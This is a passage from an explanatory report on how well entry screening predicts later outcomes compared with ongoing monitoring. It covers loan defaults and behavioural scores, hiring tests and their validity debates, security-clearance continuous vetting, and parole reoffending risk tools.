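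But a life event usually does not lead to default. *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, a study of unemployment and mortgage default, found that more than 80% of unemployed households whose savings would not cover even one month's mortgage payment were still up to date. An application can therefore contain useful information about who would cope with a setback, even if it does not help predict who will have one.

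A made-up example shows how this limits a screen. Suppose that borrowers default only if they lose their jobs, and that half of a lender's borrowers have secure jobs and good savings. Over two years, 5% of this half lose their jobs and a fifth of those default, so the default rate is 1%. In the other half, 15% lose their jobs and three-fifths of those default, so the rate is 9%.

Even a lender that knew which half each applicant belonged to would achieve an AUC of only 0.71, because it could not know who would lose their jobs. If it later found out who had, it could rank the same borrowers with an AUC of 0.98.

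### What lenders learn from repayments

Lenders do not usually hear about a lost job directly, but they can see a missed payment or a credit card balance nearing its limit. Behavioural scores use this information to reassess existing customers, often every month. *Dynamic and Behavioral Scoring*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how lenders use these scores to change credit limits and prices, or to contact struggling borrowers sooner.

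Accounting rules also require banks to keep reassessing risk. Under IFRS 9, an international standard in force since 2018, a bank must recognise the losses it expects over the rest of a loan's life once the risk has risen significantly since it made the loan. A payment 30 days late is a typical sign of this.

Albanesi and Vamossy's results give a rough idea of how much easier prediction becomes once repayment problems have begun. They used each person's current score in every quarter, so the scores behind their AUC of 0.856 already reflected any recent missed payments. As described above, the AUC was lower among people who were up to date. The difference is an imperfect measure of the benefit of reassessment because it compares different groups of people. A better test would compare how well the original and latest scores predict default for the same borrowers.

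Some of the gain from newer information also comes too late to be much use. A borrower who is already 60 days behind is at risk of reaching 90 days, but the lender has less time to act than it had after the first missed payment. A fair comparison between an application score and a behavioural score must therefore include how far ahead each one predicts.

Newer information also helps only if the lender uses it well. Among people already behind on a debt, the credit score that Albanesi and Vamossy tested was poor at separating those who would default from those who would recover. Its AUC was between 0.61 and 0.67 in every group, while their own model, which used the same credit files, achieved about 0.85.

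Lenders can also use the outcomes of recent loans to correct the model they apply to new applicants. Rajan and colleagues tested this by adding newer loans to their training data. The average gap between predicted and actual default rates fell from 14.7 to 8.3 percentage points for loans from 2005, and from 25.5 to 15.1 for loans from 2006. A lender could not have achieved improvements this large at the time, because the two-year outcome period for the newest training loans had not ended when the next year's applicants arrived.

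How much a lender gains from spotting a likely default after approval depends on the type of loan. A credit card company can lower the customer's limit before they borrow more. A mortgage lender has already paid out the full amount, so it can't reduce the loan, but it may still be able to prevent a default by temporarily lowering the payments.

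## Hiring tests and later performance and misconduct

Most employers can't measure how well someone works as directly as a lender can count missed payments. Hiring researchers usually rely on supervisors' ratings instead, so most of their figures measure how well a test predicts a supervisor's opinion.

### The tests and the ratings they predict

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. A job knowledge test covers facts and procedures the job requires. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job. A cognitive ability test measures general reasoning. Biographical data, or biodata, are answers to questions about a person's past. In the more accurate version, the employer weights each answer by how well it predicted earlier workers'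 performance. An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to identify people likely to steal, skip work or break rules. Applicants can fake answers on an integrity test more easily than they can fake a work sample.

*Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that split the variation in performance ratings into its sources. Only about 20–30% of that variation reflects the person rated. Much of the rest reflects the supervisor, who may be lenient with everyone or dislike one employee's way of working. A test at admission can't predict how a supervisor the applicant has never met will differ from others in these ways.

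Researchers adjust for unreliable supervisor ratings by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability is roughly how closely two supervisors agree about the same people. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that their 2022 re-analysis used a reliability of 0.60. At that reliability, a published validity of 0.42 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 with the ratings supervisors actually give.

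Foster and colleagues propose a more generous adjustment. They treat 25% of the variation in ratings as the most that a test could explain. A correlation of 0.20 explains 4% of all the variation, but 16% of the part they consider predictable. This is equivalent to doubling the correlation. In *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do*, Ozkum compared the method with a simulation and found that it greatly overstated the tests' predictive power.

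The choice of outcome can matter even more than the adjustment. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites results from Project A, a large US Army study. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.65 with soldiers' general proficiency, but at only 0.15 with ratings from their supervisors and peers. Project A included hands-on tests, in which a soldier might repair a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps. Such tests measure what people can do when they try hard for a short time, while supervisors see what people usually do, which also depends on how hard they work when nobody is testing them.

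### Why the 2022 revision lowered the estimates

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of the evidence was the standard reference for more than two decades, with over 6,500 citations. The re-analysis by Sackett and colleagues lowered most of its figures and changed their ranking.

| Test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Lower end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
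| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biodata, weighted by past results | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The last column gives the figure that a test's validity would fall below in about one setting in ten. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but a cautious employer might prefer biodata, which have a higher figure in that column.

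Newer data explain some of the changes, but the main dispute is about the correction for range restriction. Researchers usually know the spread of applicants' scores only from predictive studies. In many of those studies the employer also used the test to choose whom to hire, so the correction calculated from them is large. Earlier meta-analyses applied this correction to every study, although most were concurrent studies of employees hired on some other basis.

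Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on interview scores alone, and those scores correlate at 0.5 with a cognitive test the employer has never used. If researchers later give the staff that test, the staff's scores will be about 92% as spread out as those of all applicants. If the employer had hired the top half on the cognitive test itself, the figure would be 60%. Correcting the first group's results as if the employer had hired on the test will usually overstate the test's validity. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating how much hiring had narrowed the spread of scores.

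### The critics' replies

In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object that restriction may have occurred even when good information about it is lacking. They add that even a small reduction in the spread of scores can require a substantial correction.

In the example above, suppose the cognitive test correlates at 0.30 with performance among all applicants. If the interview correlates at 0.4 with performance, the test's correlation falls to 0.20 among the people hired, although their test scores are still 92% as spread out as those of all applicants. If the interview correlates at 0.2, the test's correlation falls only to 0.26. So leaving out the correction is a bigger mistake when the employer's earlier methods predicted performance well.

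Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, argue that Sackett and colleagues ignored real evidence of range restriction. Most of the older data on cognitive tests come from the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. Hunter had estimated that workers' scores in these studies were 67% as spread out as applicants'. He had no data on applicants, so he pooled workers from many jobs as a substitute.

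In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues applied Hunter's method to a newer set of studies of about 38,000 people. They reduced the pooled spread by 10%, because applicants for one job vary less than workers in general, and found that workers' scores were about 94% as spread out as applicants'. Another team's re-analysis of the older studies implies 86% after the same reduction. The standard formula corrects an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 using Hunter's estimate, 0.29 using 86% and 0.26 using 94%. The newer estimates support a much smaller correction than Hunter's, though some correction may still be needed.

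Recent studies also report lower figures for cognitive tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and job performance, or 0.22 after corrections. Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that an earlier version of this database contained too many studies designed to promote rival tests. Sackett and colleagues checked and found no difference in the validity of cognitive tests between studies where another test improved on cognitive ability and studies where it did not.

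Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, offer another reason for the decline. They examined 649 validity coefficients from four periods and attribute the drop to rising education. Employers increasingly require degrees, so applicants who take the test have already passed a screen that partly measures the same ability. A test can therefore become less predictive even if it hasn't changed.

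Researchers still dispute the ranking of tests. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2022 ranking compares some validities corrected for range restriction with uncorrected ones. The problem affects interviews too. *Moving Forward Indirectly* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2014) corrected for indirect range restriction and estimated a validity of about 0.70 for the most structured interviews. *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing* (Woods and Patterson, 2024) recommends giving cognitive tests less weight in graduate and professional hiring. Several of the revision's main critics defended the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

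The choice of estimate matters a great deal to an employer deciding which test to buy, but less to one deciding whether to supervise the people it hires. Even at Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51, a cognitive test leaves 74% of the variation in performance unexplained. Combinations of tests predict better, and Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.61 for six methods together, or 0.56 if the employer gives cognitive ability no weight. Even at 0.61, the standard deviation of performance among people with the same combined score would be about 79% of that among all applicants.

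### What a correlation of 0.42 means for one hire

Suppose an employer uses a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, and that scores and performance both follow a normal curve. If it picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score, it will get the better performer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin.

A candidate who scores one standard deviation above average in the interview, better than about 84% of applicants, has a 68% chance of performing better than the average applicant and an 11% chance of being in the worst quarter. The 11% risk is less than half the 25% risk of choosing an applicant at random, but the employer can't tell from the score which one in nine of these candidates will perform that badly.

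An employer also does not know how well its own interview predicts performance. Sackett and colleagues' estimates imply that validity lies between 0.18 and 0.66 in 80% of settings. The chance of picking the better of two candidates would then range from 56% to 73%.

### Integrity tests and misconduct

Someone can perform well in the job and still steal from the employer, so a test that predicts good ratings may predict misconduct poorly. Integrity tests address misconduct more directly. In *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) combined 665 validity coefficients and estimated a validity of 0.41 for supervisors' ratings. They also concluded that the tests predicted misconduct well. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report on the same research, reports that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better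 than theft alone.

In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues analyzed 104 studies that met stricter criteria and obtained much lower figures for performance. The corrected validity was 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for misconduct. Studies by test publishers gave a validity of 0.27 for job performance, and other studies gave 0.12. Publishers have a financial interest in good results, but they may also run different kinds of studies, so the gap alone does not prove bias.

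The figure for misconduct depends heavily on who reports the misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a figure of 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but 0.15 with employers' records and 0.11 with reports from other people. People who readily admit to faults may do so both on the test and in the later survey, which would inflate the first figure. Employers' records omit whatever the employer failed to detect, which would lower the second. The true figure could lie between these estimates.

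In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012), Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran replied that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge's team answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that, of the studies in the 1993 analysis that they could obtain, only about 30% met their criteria. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which studies to include.

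If 5% of employees have a recorded offence, a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69, similar to that of the tools for predicting reoffending described earlier. But with a cut-off that flags 10% of harmless applicants, about 87% of the people flagged will be harmless.

### Criminal records

Many employers also treat a criminal record as a warning sign. *Criminal Background and Job Performance*, by Dylan Minor, Nicola Persico and Deborah Weiss (2018), compared employees with and without records in sales and customer service jobs. Those with records stayed longer and were less likely to quit. Some results suggested that they were more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct in sales, but the evidence was weaker in customer service.

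The US military provides a larger test because it sometimes grants waivers to recruits with felony records. Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eiko Strader (2018), in *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, compared these recruits with others who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. The two groups left early at similar rates. Recruits with felony records were promoted faster but were slightly more likely to leave because of a legal offence.

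These recruits had passed a careful individual review, and the military supervised them far more closely than most employers supervise their staff. The results therefore do not show how everyone with a felony record would behave in an ordinary job, but they suggest that an employer who automatically rejects such people will turn away many who would have done well.

### Whether accuracy fades with time in the job

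If the qualities that matter in a job change as people gain experience, a test may predict performance in the first year better than in the fifth. *Adding a Dimension* (Charles Hulin, Rebecca Henry and Sharon Noon, 1990) reviewed studies that measured performance repeatedly and concluded that predictive accuracy usually declines over time. *Degradation of Validity Over Time* (Charles Keil and Jose Cortina, 2001) also found declines for several kinds of ability test, although the decline was not always steady.

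Gerald Barrett and colleagues objected in 1992 that Hulin's evidence had limited relevance to hiring. Much of the research on how tests' predictive power fades over time uses laboratory tasks or students' grades. People in those settings may practise one narrow skill until differences in general ability matter less, whereas workers can keep facing new problems. Turnover can also make predictive power seem to decline, because the range of performance narrows further when the weakest performers leave.

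Among 10,088 people in 31 American military occupations, the relationship between scores on the military entrance test and job performance was almost the same at different levels of experience. This suggests that the test's predictive value does not decline greatly over time, but the data compare different people rather than following individuals through their careers. The evidence on hiring tests is too mixed to support a general rate at which they lose predictive value.

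### What employers learn after hiring

Economists have studied employer learning, in which employers replace their first guess about a worker with what they observe. In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2001), Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret used a survey of young Americans who had taken a cognitive test whose results employers generally did not see. As these people gained experience, their test scores became more closely related to their pay, while their years of schooling became less so. This is what one would expect if employers relied on education at first and later paid for the ability they had seen at work.

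Fabian Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimated that employers' initial errors in judging workers shrink by half within about three years. This estimate assumes that the link between test scores and pay grows because employers learn, but part of the growth could arise because people with higher scores acquire skills faster. Lisa Kahn and Lange (2014) used 20 years of pay and performance data from one large firm to separate the two explanations, and found that both mattered. Because workers' productivity keeps changing, an employer that stopped observing them after three years would gradually judge them less accurately.

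Schools allow a more direct comparison of credentials with early performance. Robert Gordon, Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger studied teachers in Los Angeles in *Identifying Effective Teachers Using Performance on the Job* (2006). Whether teachers held the usual certificate made little difference to how much their pupils learned. Teachers' results in their first two years were a far better predictor of how much their later pupils learned.

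The researchers ranked teachers by their pupils' progress in those two years, then looked at the third year. Pupils of teachers from the top quarter gained about 5 percentile points compared with similar pupils, while pupils of teachers from the bottom quarter lost about 5. This 10-point gap is probably not due to luck in the early results, because it appeared with a new class. But schools don't assign pupils to teachers at random, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Also, while a school waits for two years of results, the pupils of a weak new teacher lose out.

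### From periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting

The US government has explicitly moved from repeatedly screening people with security clearances to monitoring them. Investigators check a person's background before the government grants a clearance. Under the old system, ClearanceJobs reports, that person might not be vetted again until a reinvestigation five years later.

Continuous vetting replaced most of these reinvestigations in the early 2020s. It combines automated record checks with information from agencies and investigations prompted by events, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). An executive order still requires periodic reinvestigation, but enrolment in continuous vetting now satisfies that requirement, as *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* explains. About 948,000 employees of private contractors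 are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, an official said at a meeting covered by ExecutiveGov.

If employees are reinvestigated every five years and an arrest is equally likely at any point in that cycle, the next reinvestigation will come two and a half years after the arrest on average. An automated check that finds the arrest within a month would therefore alert the agency about 29 months sooner. This gain disappears if the employee reports the arrest promptly, as some do.

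The Performance Accountability Council separates continuous vetting alerts that were new to the agency from those about matters someone had already reported. It concludes that continuous vetting still finds useful information that agencies did not know. But its progress report omits the average gain in warning time and the number of alerts that led an agency to withdraw a clearance. The official figures are therefore better evidence that continuous vetting detects problems than that it prevents harm.

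Agencies also rely on vetting after entry because most people start work before the initial investigation is complete. About 80% seem to start after a preliminary decision based on partial checks, such as fingerprints and the forms they filled in, although only about half of agencies supplied figures.

More alerts also create more work. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, pending cases in which an alert needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Some alerts concern people who have changed employers and are hard to contact. Others concern people still at work, and ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved case can stop them from moving to a new contract while they remain in their current trusted position.

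## Parole risk tools and later reoffending

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess coded 21 facts about each of more than 3,000 men paroled from an Illinois prison, such as age, type of offence and length of sentence. The facts associated with reoffending formed the basis of the first objective prediction device, according to the New Zealand Department of Corrections. The department's *Assessing risk of re-offending* explains that risk scores now inform decisions from pre-trial custody to parole. A score may help a parole board decide whether to release someone and a parole officer decide how closely to supervise them.

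### From a criminal record to a risk band

Static risk factors are facts that no treatment can change, such as past convictions. Dynamic risk factors, such as work and drug use, can change after release.

In New Zealand's static tool, a computer uses 16 facts about a person, including age, sex and the frequency and seriousness of past crimes, to calculate the probability that they will return to prison for a new conviction within five years. Stone, Lloyd and colleagues (2023) give its AUC as 0.76 in *Trajectories of Change in Acute Dynamic Risk Ratings*.

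Parole officers in New Zealand and Iowa score changeable facts with the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry, or DRAOR. It has six "stable" items that change over months or years, such as impulse control, and seven "acute" items that can change within days, such as anger, drug use and problems at work. Another six items cover strengths, such as supportive relationships. The officer gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, mostly on the basis of an interview. In Iowa the total is

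stable + acute − strengths.

*Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry* (Rieger, Perley-Robertson and Serin, 2024) describes how Iowa uses the DRAOR total to adjust a person's level of supervision. A mostly static 13-item tool first places the person on one of five levels. A DRAOR total of 2 or less then moves them down a level, 3 to 9 leaves them where they are, and 10 or more moves them up. Officers can override the result.

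Suppose a man's record puts him on level 3, and he scores 7 on the stable items, 6 on the acute items and 2 on strengths, which are subtracted. His total is 11, so he moves up to level 4. If he then finds steady work and stops using drugs, his acute score might fall from 6 to 2. His total would be 7, and he would return to level 3 even though his criminal record had not changed.

### What counts as reoffending

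A parole agency usually learns that a parolee has committed a crime only if someone reports it and the police identify a suspect. Researchers therefore measure reoffending by counting arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison. An arrest may be mistaken. A conviction requires more proof, but counting only convictions misses more crimes.

Viljoen, Gray and colleagues, in *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?*, had both official records and self-reports for 156 young people on probation around Vancouver. Official records showed an average of 0.53 new charges per assessment period. On a questionnaire about 23 kinds of offence in the previous three months, the average score was 6.0. For violence, the averages were 0.06 charges and a score of 2.0. The questionnaire produces a score rather than an exact count and includes minor offences, but the gap is too large for these differences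 to explain all of it.

Many studies also count breaches of parole conditions as reoffending. Stone and colleagues studied a New Zealand sample in which 42% of releases ended in a recorded failure during follow-up. Convictions for technical violations, which include parole breaches and drug use, followed 30% of releases, compared with 11% for non-violent crimes against others and 8% for violent or sexual crimes.

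Breaches are a particular problem for tools that parole officers score themselves, because closer supervision uncovers more violations and the officer who sets the score also looks for them. This is less of a concern in New Zealand, where a breach required formal prosecution and conviction, than in places where officers have more discretion.

### How accurately the tools rank people

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviews 36 studies of 597,665 people. The tools inform sentencing, but many of the samples were people leaving prison, and several were parolees. In the 16 studies with more than 500 participants and no tool developers among their authors, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

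| Tool | Larger independent studies | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised | 6 | 0.64 |
| Static-99 (sexual reoffending) | 4 | 0.66 |
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | 2 | 0.62 |
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment | 2 | 0.73 |

Smaller studies and studies by a tool's developers typically reported better results. The gap alone does not prove bias, as with the publishers of integrity tests, but an agency that buys a tool because of its developers' results should probably expect worse results in practice. Of the 11 tools in the review, two had no studies that met the review's criteria, and another two had evidence only from their developers.

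The same caution applies to OxRec, which Fazel and colleagues mention as a better example, with an AUC of 0.76. Seena Fazel, the review's lead author, led OxRec's development.

Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but there were so few cases that the true ratio could have been 1.

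The review rated 14 of the 16 larger independent studies as having a high risk of bias. In ten of the 16, researchers had records from only one state or region, so anyone who reoffended elsewhere would have been counted as not reoffending. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that the rating scale, which comes from medicine, may be too strict for research on crime. They also note that risk tools are usually more accurate than people predicting without a structured method, so a parole board that abandoned its tool because of a low AUC might make less accurate predictions.

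An earlier review, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), reported that in the median study of violence tools, 41% of the people rated as risky went on to offend violently, and 91% of the people rated as safe did not. The second figure is high largely because most people in these samples did not commit another violent offence.

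Psychiatrists face a decision much like a parole board's when they consider discharging someone from a secure hospital. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left such hospitals. Four tools had enough good evidence to combine, and their pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Only one study reported calibration, and 49 of the 50 had a high risk of bias.

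About 12% of these patients have a new conviction for violence within two years of discharge. If a hospital used the screen with an AUC of 0.70 from the earlier example and discharged only the patients it didn't flag, 9.7% of those discharged would have a new conviction for violence within two years, instead of 12%. For every 1,000 patients assessed, the hospital would keep 88 who would not have been convicted of violence in that time.

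### A forecasting contest in Georgia

Older tools might perform badly because they just add up points, and modern machine learning might do better. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, ran a contest that offers some evidence on this. More than 70 teams entered.

*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes a forecasting competition that used data on more than 25,000 people whom Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. Teams built models using the outcomes of about 18,000 of them, then forecast the probability that each of the other 7,807 would be arrested for a new crime.

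The contest had a separate round for each of the first three years after release. For the first round, teams had only facts known at release. Before the second round, the organisers removed everyone arrested in the first year and added information from supervision, such as drug tests, jobs and changes of address. Before the final round, they removed everyone arrested in the second year.

The main measure of error was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a model gives someone a 30% chance of arrest, the squared error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if an arrest follows and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if not. Giving everyone a 50% chance produces a score of 0.25. A better comparison for the men in the contest is a model that gives every man the average arrest rate for men.

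| Year after release | Men arrested, among those not arrested before | Error using the average rate | Error of the best entry | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.215 | 0.190 | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.188 | 0.154 | 18% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.164 | 0.146 | 11% |

The errors fell each year even for the model that used only the average rate, because arrests became less common and Brier scores tend to be lower for rarer events. The last column is therefore more informative than the scores. Using only the facts known at release, the best of 57 entries reduced the error by about a ninth.

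### What one prize-winning model could do

*Forecasting Recidivism* (Zopluoglu, 2022) gives a fuller account of an entry that came third in its category for the first year. The model had an AUC of 0.707, and its most important predictors were earlier arrests, age at release and gang membership.

When set to flag everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%, the model flagged 22.6% of the people whom police arrested that year, and 59% of its flags were correct. About 2,350 of the 7,807 people in the test were arrested, so these rates imply that the model flagged roughly 890 people, of whom about 530 were arrested and 360 were not. It failed to flag about 1,820 people who were arrested.

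About 26% of the people the model did not flag were arrested, compared with 30% of the whole group. A parole board that refused release to everyone flagged would still have had almost as much reason to supervise the people it released. Predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been right 70% of the time, and the model's yes-or-no predictions were right 72% of the time.

With the cut-off raised to 70%, the model was right about 82% of the people it flagged, but it flagged only 1.2% of those who were later arrested. Zopluoglu calls the models "mediocre at best" and argues that nobody should use them to make decisions about individuals' lives.

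More complicated methods helped very little. A form of logistic regression had an AUC of 0.705, while a popular machine learning method had 0.708 using only the contest's data. Adding hundreds of facts about local crime, poverty and unemployment lowered the machine learning model's AUC to 0.702. Zopluoglu points out that the data gave only a rough location for each person, so more precise local information might have been useful. Still, these results suggest that a lack of relevant information at release limited the forecasts more than the choice of method did.

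Predictions for the second year, which used supervision data, had an AUC of 0.734. The three most important predictors were now the number of jobs per year on parole, the share of days in work and the time between drug tests. Similar predictors remained prominent in the third year, but the AUC fell to 0.693.

The first-year and second-year models ranked different people, so the rise from 0.707 to 0.734 does not measure the value of monitoring alone. The second group had gone a year without an arrest, so it contained fewer of the people at highest risk. This could make ranking harder and hide some of the benefit of the new information.

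The new information may also look more predictive than it was. White and colleagues explain that the supervision data were averages over three years. A model forecasting the second year therefore used some information from after the events it was meant to predict. For instance, if someone lost their job because of an arrest in month 14, their share of days in work could have fallen, and the model would have used that drop to predict the arrest that caused it.

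A fair test would compare two models on everyone who had no arrest in the first year. One would use only the facts known at release, and the other would add what officers had recorded by the end of that year. The difference between their AUCs would measure how much the officers' records improved prediction.

### Whether newer scores predict better

Studies that score the same people repeatedly come closer to this test. Viljoen and colleagues distinguish several reasons why reassessment might help: an old score may go out of date, the person's risk may change, or the assessor may get to know them better.

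The strongest evidence in favour comes from *Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues, 2020), which used 68,667 DRAOR assessments of 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand. Newer scores improved predictions made from the first score, and the most recent score predicted outcomes better than an average of the earlier ones. This suggests that officers were recording real changes in risk. If each score were an imperfect measurement of a fixed level of risk, an average would normally be more reliable.

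Another New Zealand study, which followed 966 high-risk men for six months, also found that reassessment helped predict imminent reoffending. Rieger and colleagues explain that the larger New Zealand study assessed people weekly and counted reoffending in the one or two weeks after the latest score. This short time frame matters because an officer who learns on Monday that a parolee has started drinking again may be much better able to predict the parolee's conduct that week than over the following year.

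In Iowa, Rieger and colleagues compared first and latest DRAOR scores for about 11,400 adults on community supervision. The first scores predicted both new crimes and breaches over one year, and the latest scores did not improve prediction. Ralph Serin, who created DRAOR, co-wrote the study, so a financial or professional interest in the tool is unlikely to explain the negative result.

The way Iowa used the tool may explain much of the difference. Officers were supposed to update the acute items monthly and the full scale every three months, but follow-up assessments were optional for people on the two lowest supervision levels. About 58% of the sample had fewer than three assessments. For anyone assessed only once, the first and latest scores are the same, so reassessment could not have improved the prediction.

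Iowa's system also had an auto-fill feature, which the researchers expected to reduce recorded change. If the feature copies old answers into the new form, a busy officer can complete a reassessment without reconsidering them. Scores changed only slightly over time among people with at least three assessments. Because of the auto-fill feature, the Iowa study is weak evidence that people's risk stays the same, though it better supports the conclusion that requiring officers to update a form does not guarantee new information.

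Careless scoring is less likely to explain the negative result in Viljoen and colleagues' study of young people. Trained research assistants assessed them every three months, usually after an interview, and different assessors' scores agreed closely. The first scores remained predictive, with one tool's AUC for any new charge at 0.71 after three months and 0.72 after two years. Young people whose scores were consistently higher than others' offended more, but individuals did not offend more in periods when their scores were above their own average.

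The sample was small, however, and only 31 of the 156 people had a new charge for violence. With one tool, the AUC for any new charge rose from 0.73 to 0.79 when each person's average score was used instead of their first score. The difference was not statistically significant, but an improvement of that size remains possible. Three months may also be too long to wait if the relevant changes happen within days.

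The best interval between updates probably depends on the facts being scored. *Enhancing Criminogenic Needs Assessment with Regular Reassessments of Acute Dynamic Risk*, by Lloyd, Stone and Coulter, reports that one study of a tool for people convicted of sexual offences found that updating acute scores every month to six weeks worked best, and that the scores had "expired" after four to six months.

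A 2024 study added monthly DRAOR scores to the usual assessments of 244 people whom US federal probation officers in Oklahoma had placed in a high-risk category. The results differed by type of outcome.

| Outcome | Cases | Accuracy from criminal history | Accuracy with latest acute score added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure, including revocation | 126 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| New crime | 47 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
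| Violent crime | 21 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The accuracy measure is similar to an AUC but accounts for when each failure happened. The table shows the benefit of adding facts about a person's current life, and other tests in the study measured the separate benefit of updating those facts. Updated acute scores predicted all three outcomes better than the first acute scores did, although the evidence for violence was borderline and rested on 21 cases. Updating the scores for stable factors or strengths did not clearly improve the prediction of violence.

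The gain was largest when the outcome included revocations, where an officer's judgement is most likely to affect both the score and the result. The lead author, who also led the larger New Zealand study, co-wrote the 2017 version of the DRAOR scoring manual and helped develop its training programme. He and his co-authors describe the results as preliminary and call for larger studies in other districts.

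Together, these studies make it likely that frequent, careful reassessment improves short-term predictions for adults, but they do not show that a newer score is always better. They also do not show how much crime reassessment prevents. Lloyd, Stone and Coulter had no data on how officers responded when a score rose. A good response can also make an accurate score look wrong by preventing the predicted offence, as in the earlier parole example.

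Stone and colleagues summarise research showing that supervision focused only on surveillance and control generally does not reduce reoffending, while training officers to help people with problems such as work and drug use is associated with lower reoffending rates. The benefit of a new risk score therefore depends on how the officer uses it.

### How risk falls with time

Another year without an arrest is the simplest new information about someone on parole. In the Georgia contest, the annual arrest rate among men who had not yet been arrested fell from 31% to 21% by the third year. The decline was larger in the longer American follow-up described earlier, in which police had arrested 66% of released prisoners within three years and 82% within ten. Those figures imply that, among people not yet arrested, an average of about 30% were arrested each year for the first three years and about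 9% each year for the next seven.

This decline can happen even if nobody's risk changes. Suppose a prison releases 100 people who each have a 40% risk of arrest every year and 100 who each have a 10% risk. In the first year, police arrest 50 of the 200, or 25%. The remaining 150 consist of 60 high-risk and 90 low-risk people, so the arrest rate among those with no arrest so far falls to 22% in the second year and 19% in the third. After seven years, about 94% of the people without an arrest belong to the low-risk group, a far better separation of the two groups than most risk tools could have achieved at release.

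Many people change as they get older, find work or stop using drugs. An agency usually cannot tell from arrest records alone how much of the decline in rearrests over time comes from these changes and how much comes from the early arrest of the riskiest people. The distinction matters less for predicting what someone will do next, because a long period without an arrest is good evidence of lower risk in both cases.

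Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway compared men with and without criminal records in *Enduring Risk?* (2007), using police data from Racine, Wisconsin. After about seven years without a new offence, the men with records had a risk of offending similar to that of the men without. An employer who asks about convictions from any point in an applicant's life may therefore be using information that has lost most of its predictive value.

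The risk of reoffending can fall steeply with time in the community, even for people whom a tool rates as high-risk. In *High-Risk Sex Offenders May Not Be High Risk Forever* (2014), Hanson, Harris and colleagues combined 21 samples of men convicted of sexual offences. In the high-risk group, 22% committed another recorded sexual offence within five years of release. Among those who had spent ten years in the community without one, the rate over the next five years was about 4%. An agency that relied only on their original scores would still have classed these men as high-risk and greatly overestimated their risk.

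## Screening new accounts for fraud

A fraud check at account opening often has to detect an existing lie, which ought to be easier than predicting a future event. Someone who opens a bank account under a stolen name usually already intends to commit fraud, and the application may contain signs of it, such as a phone number that doesn't work. By contrast, a borrower who will lose their job next year usually doesn't know it when they apply for a loan.

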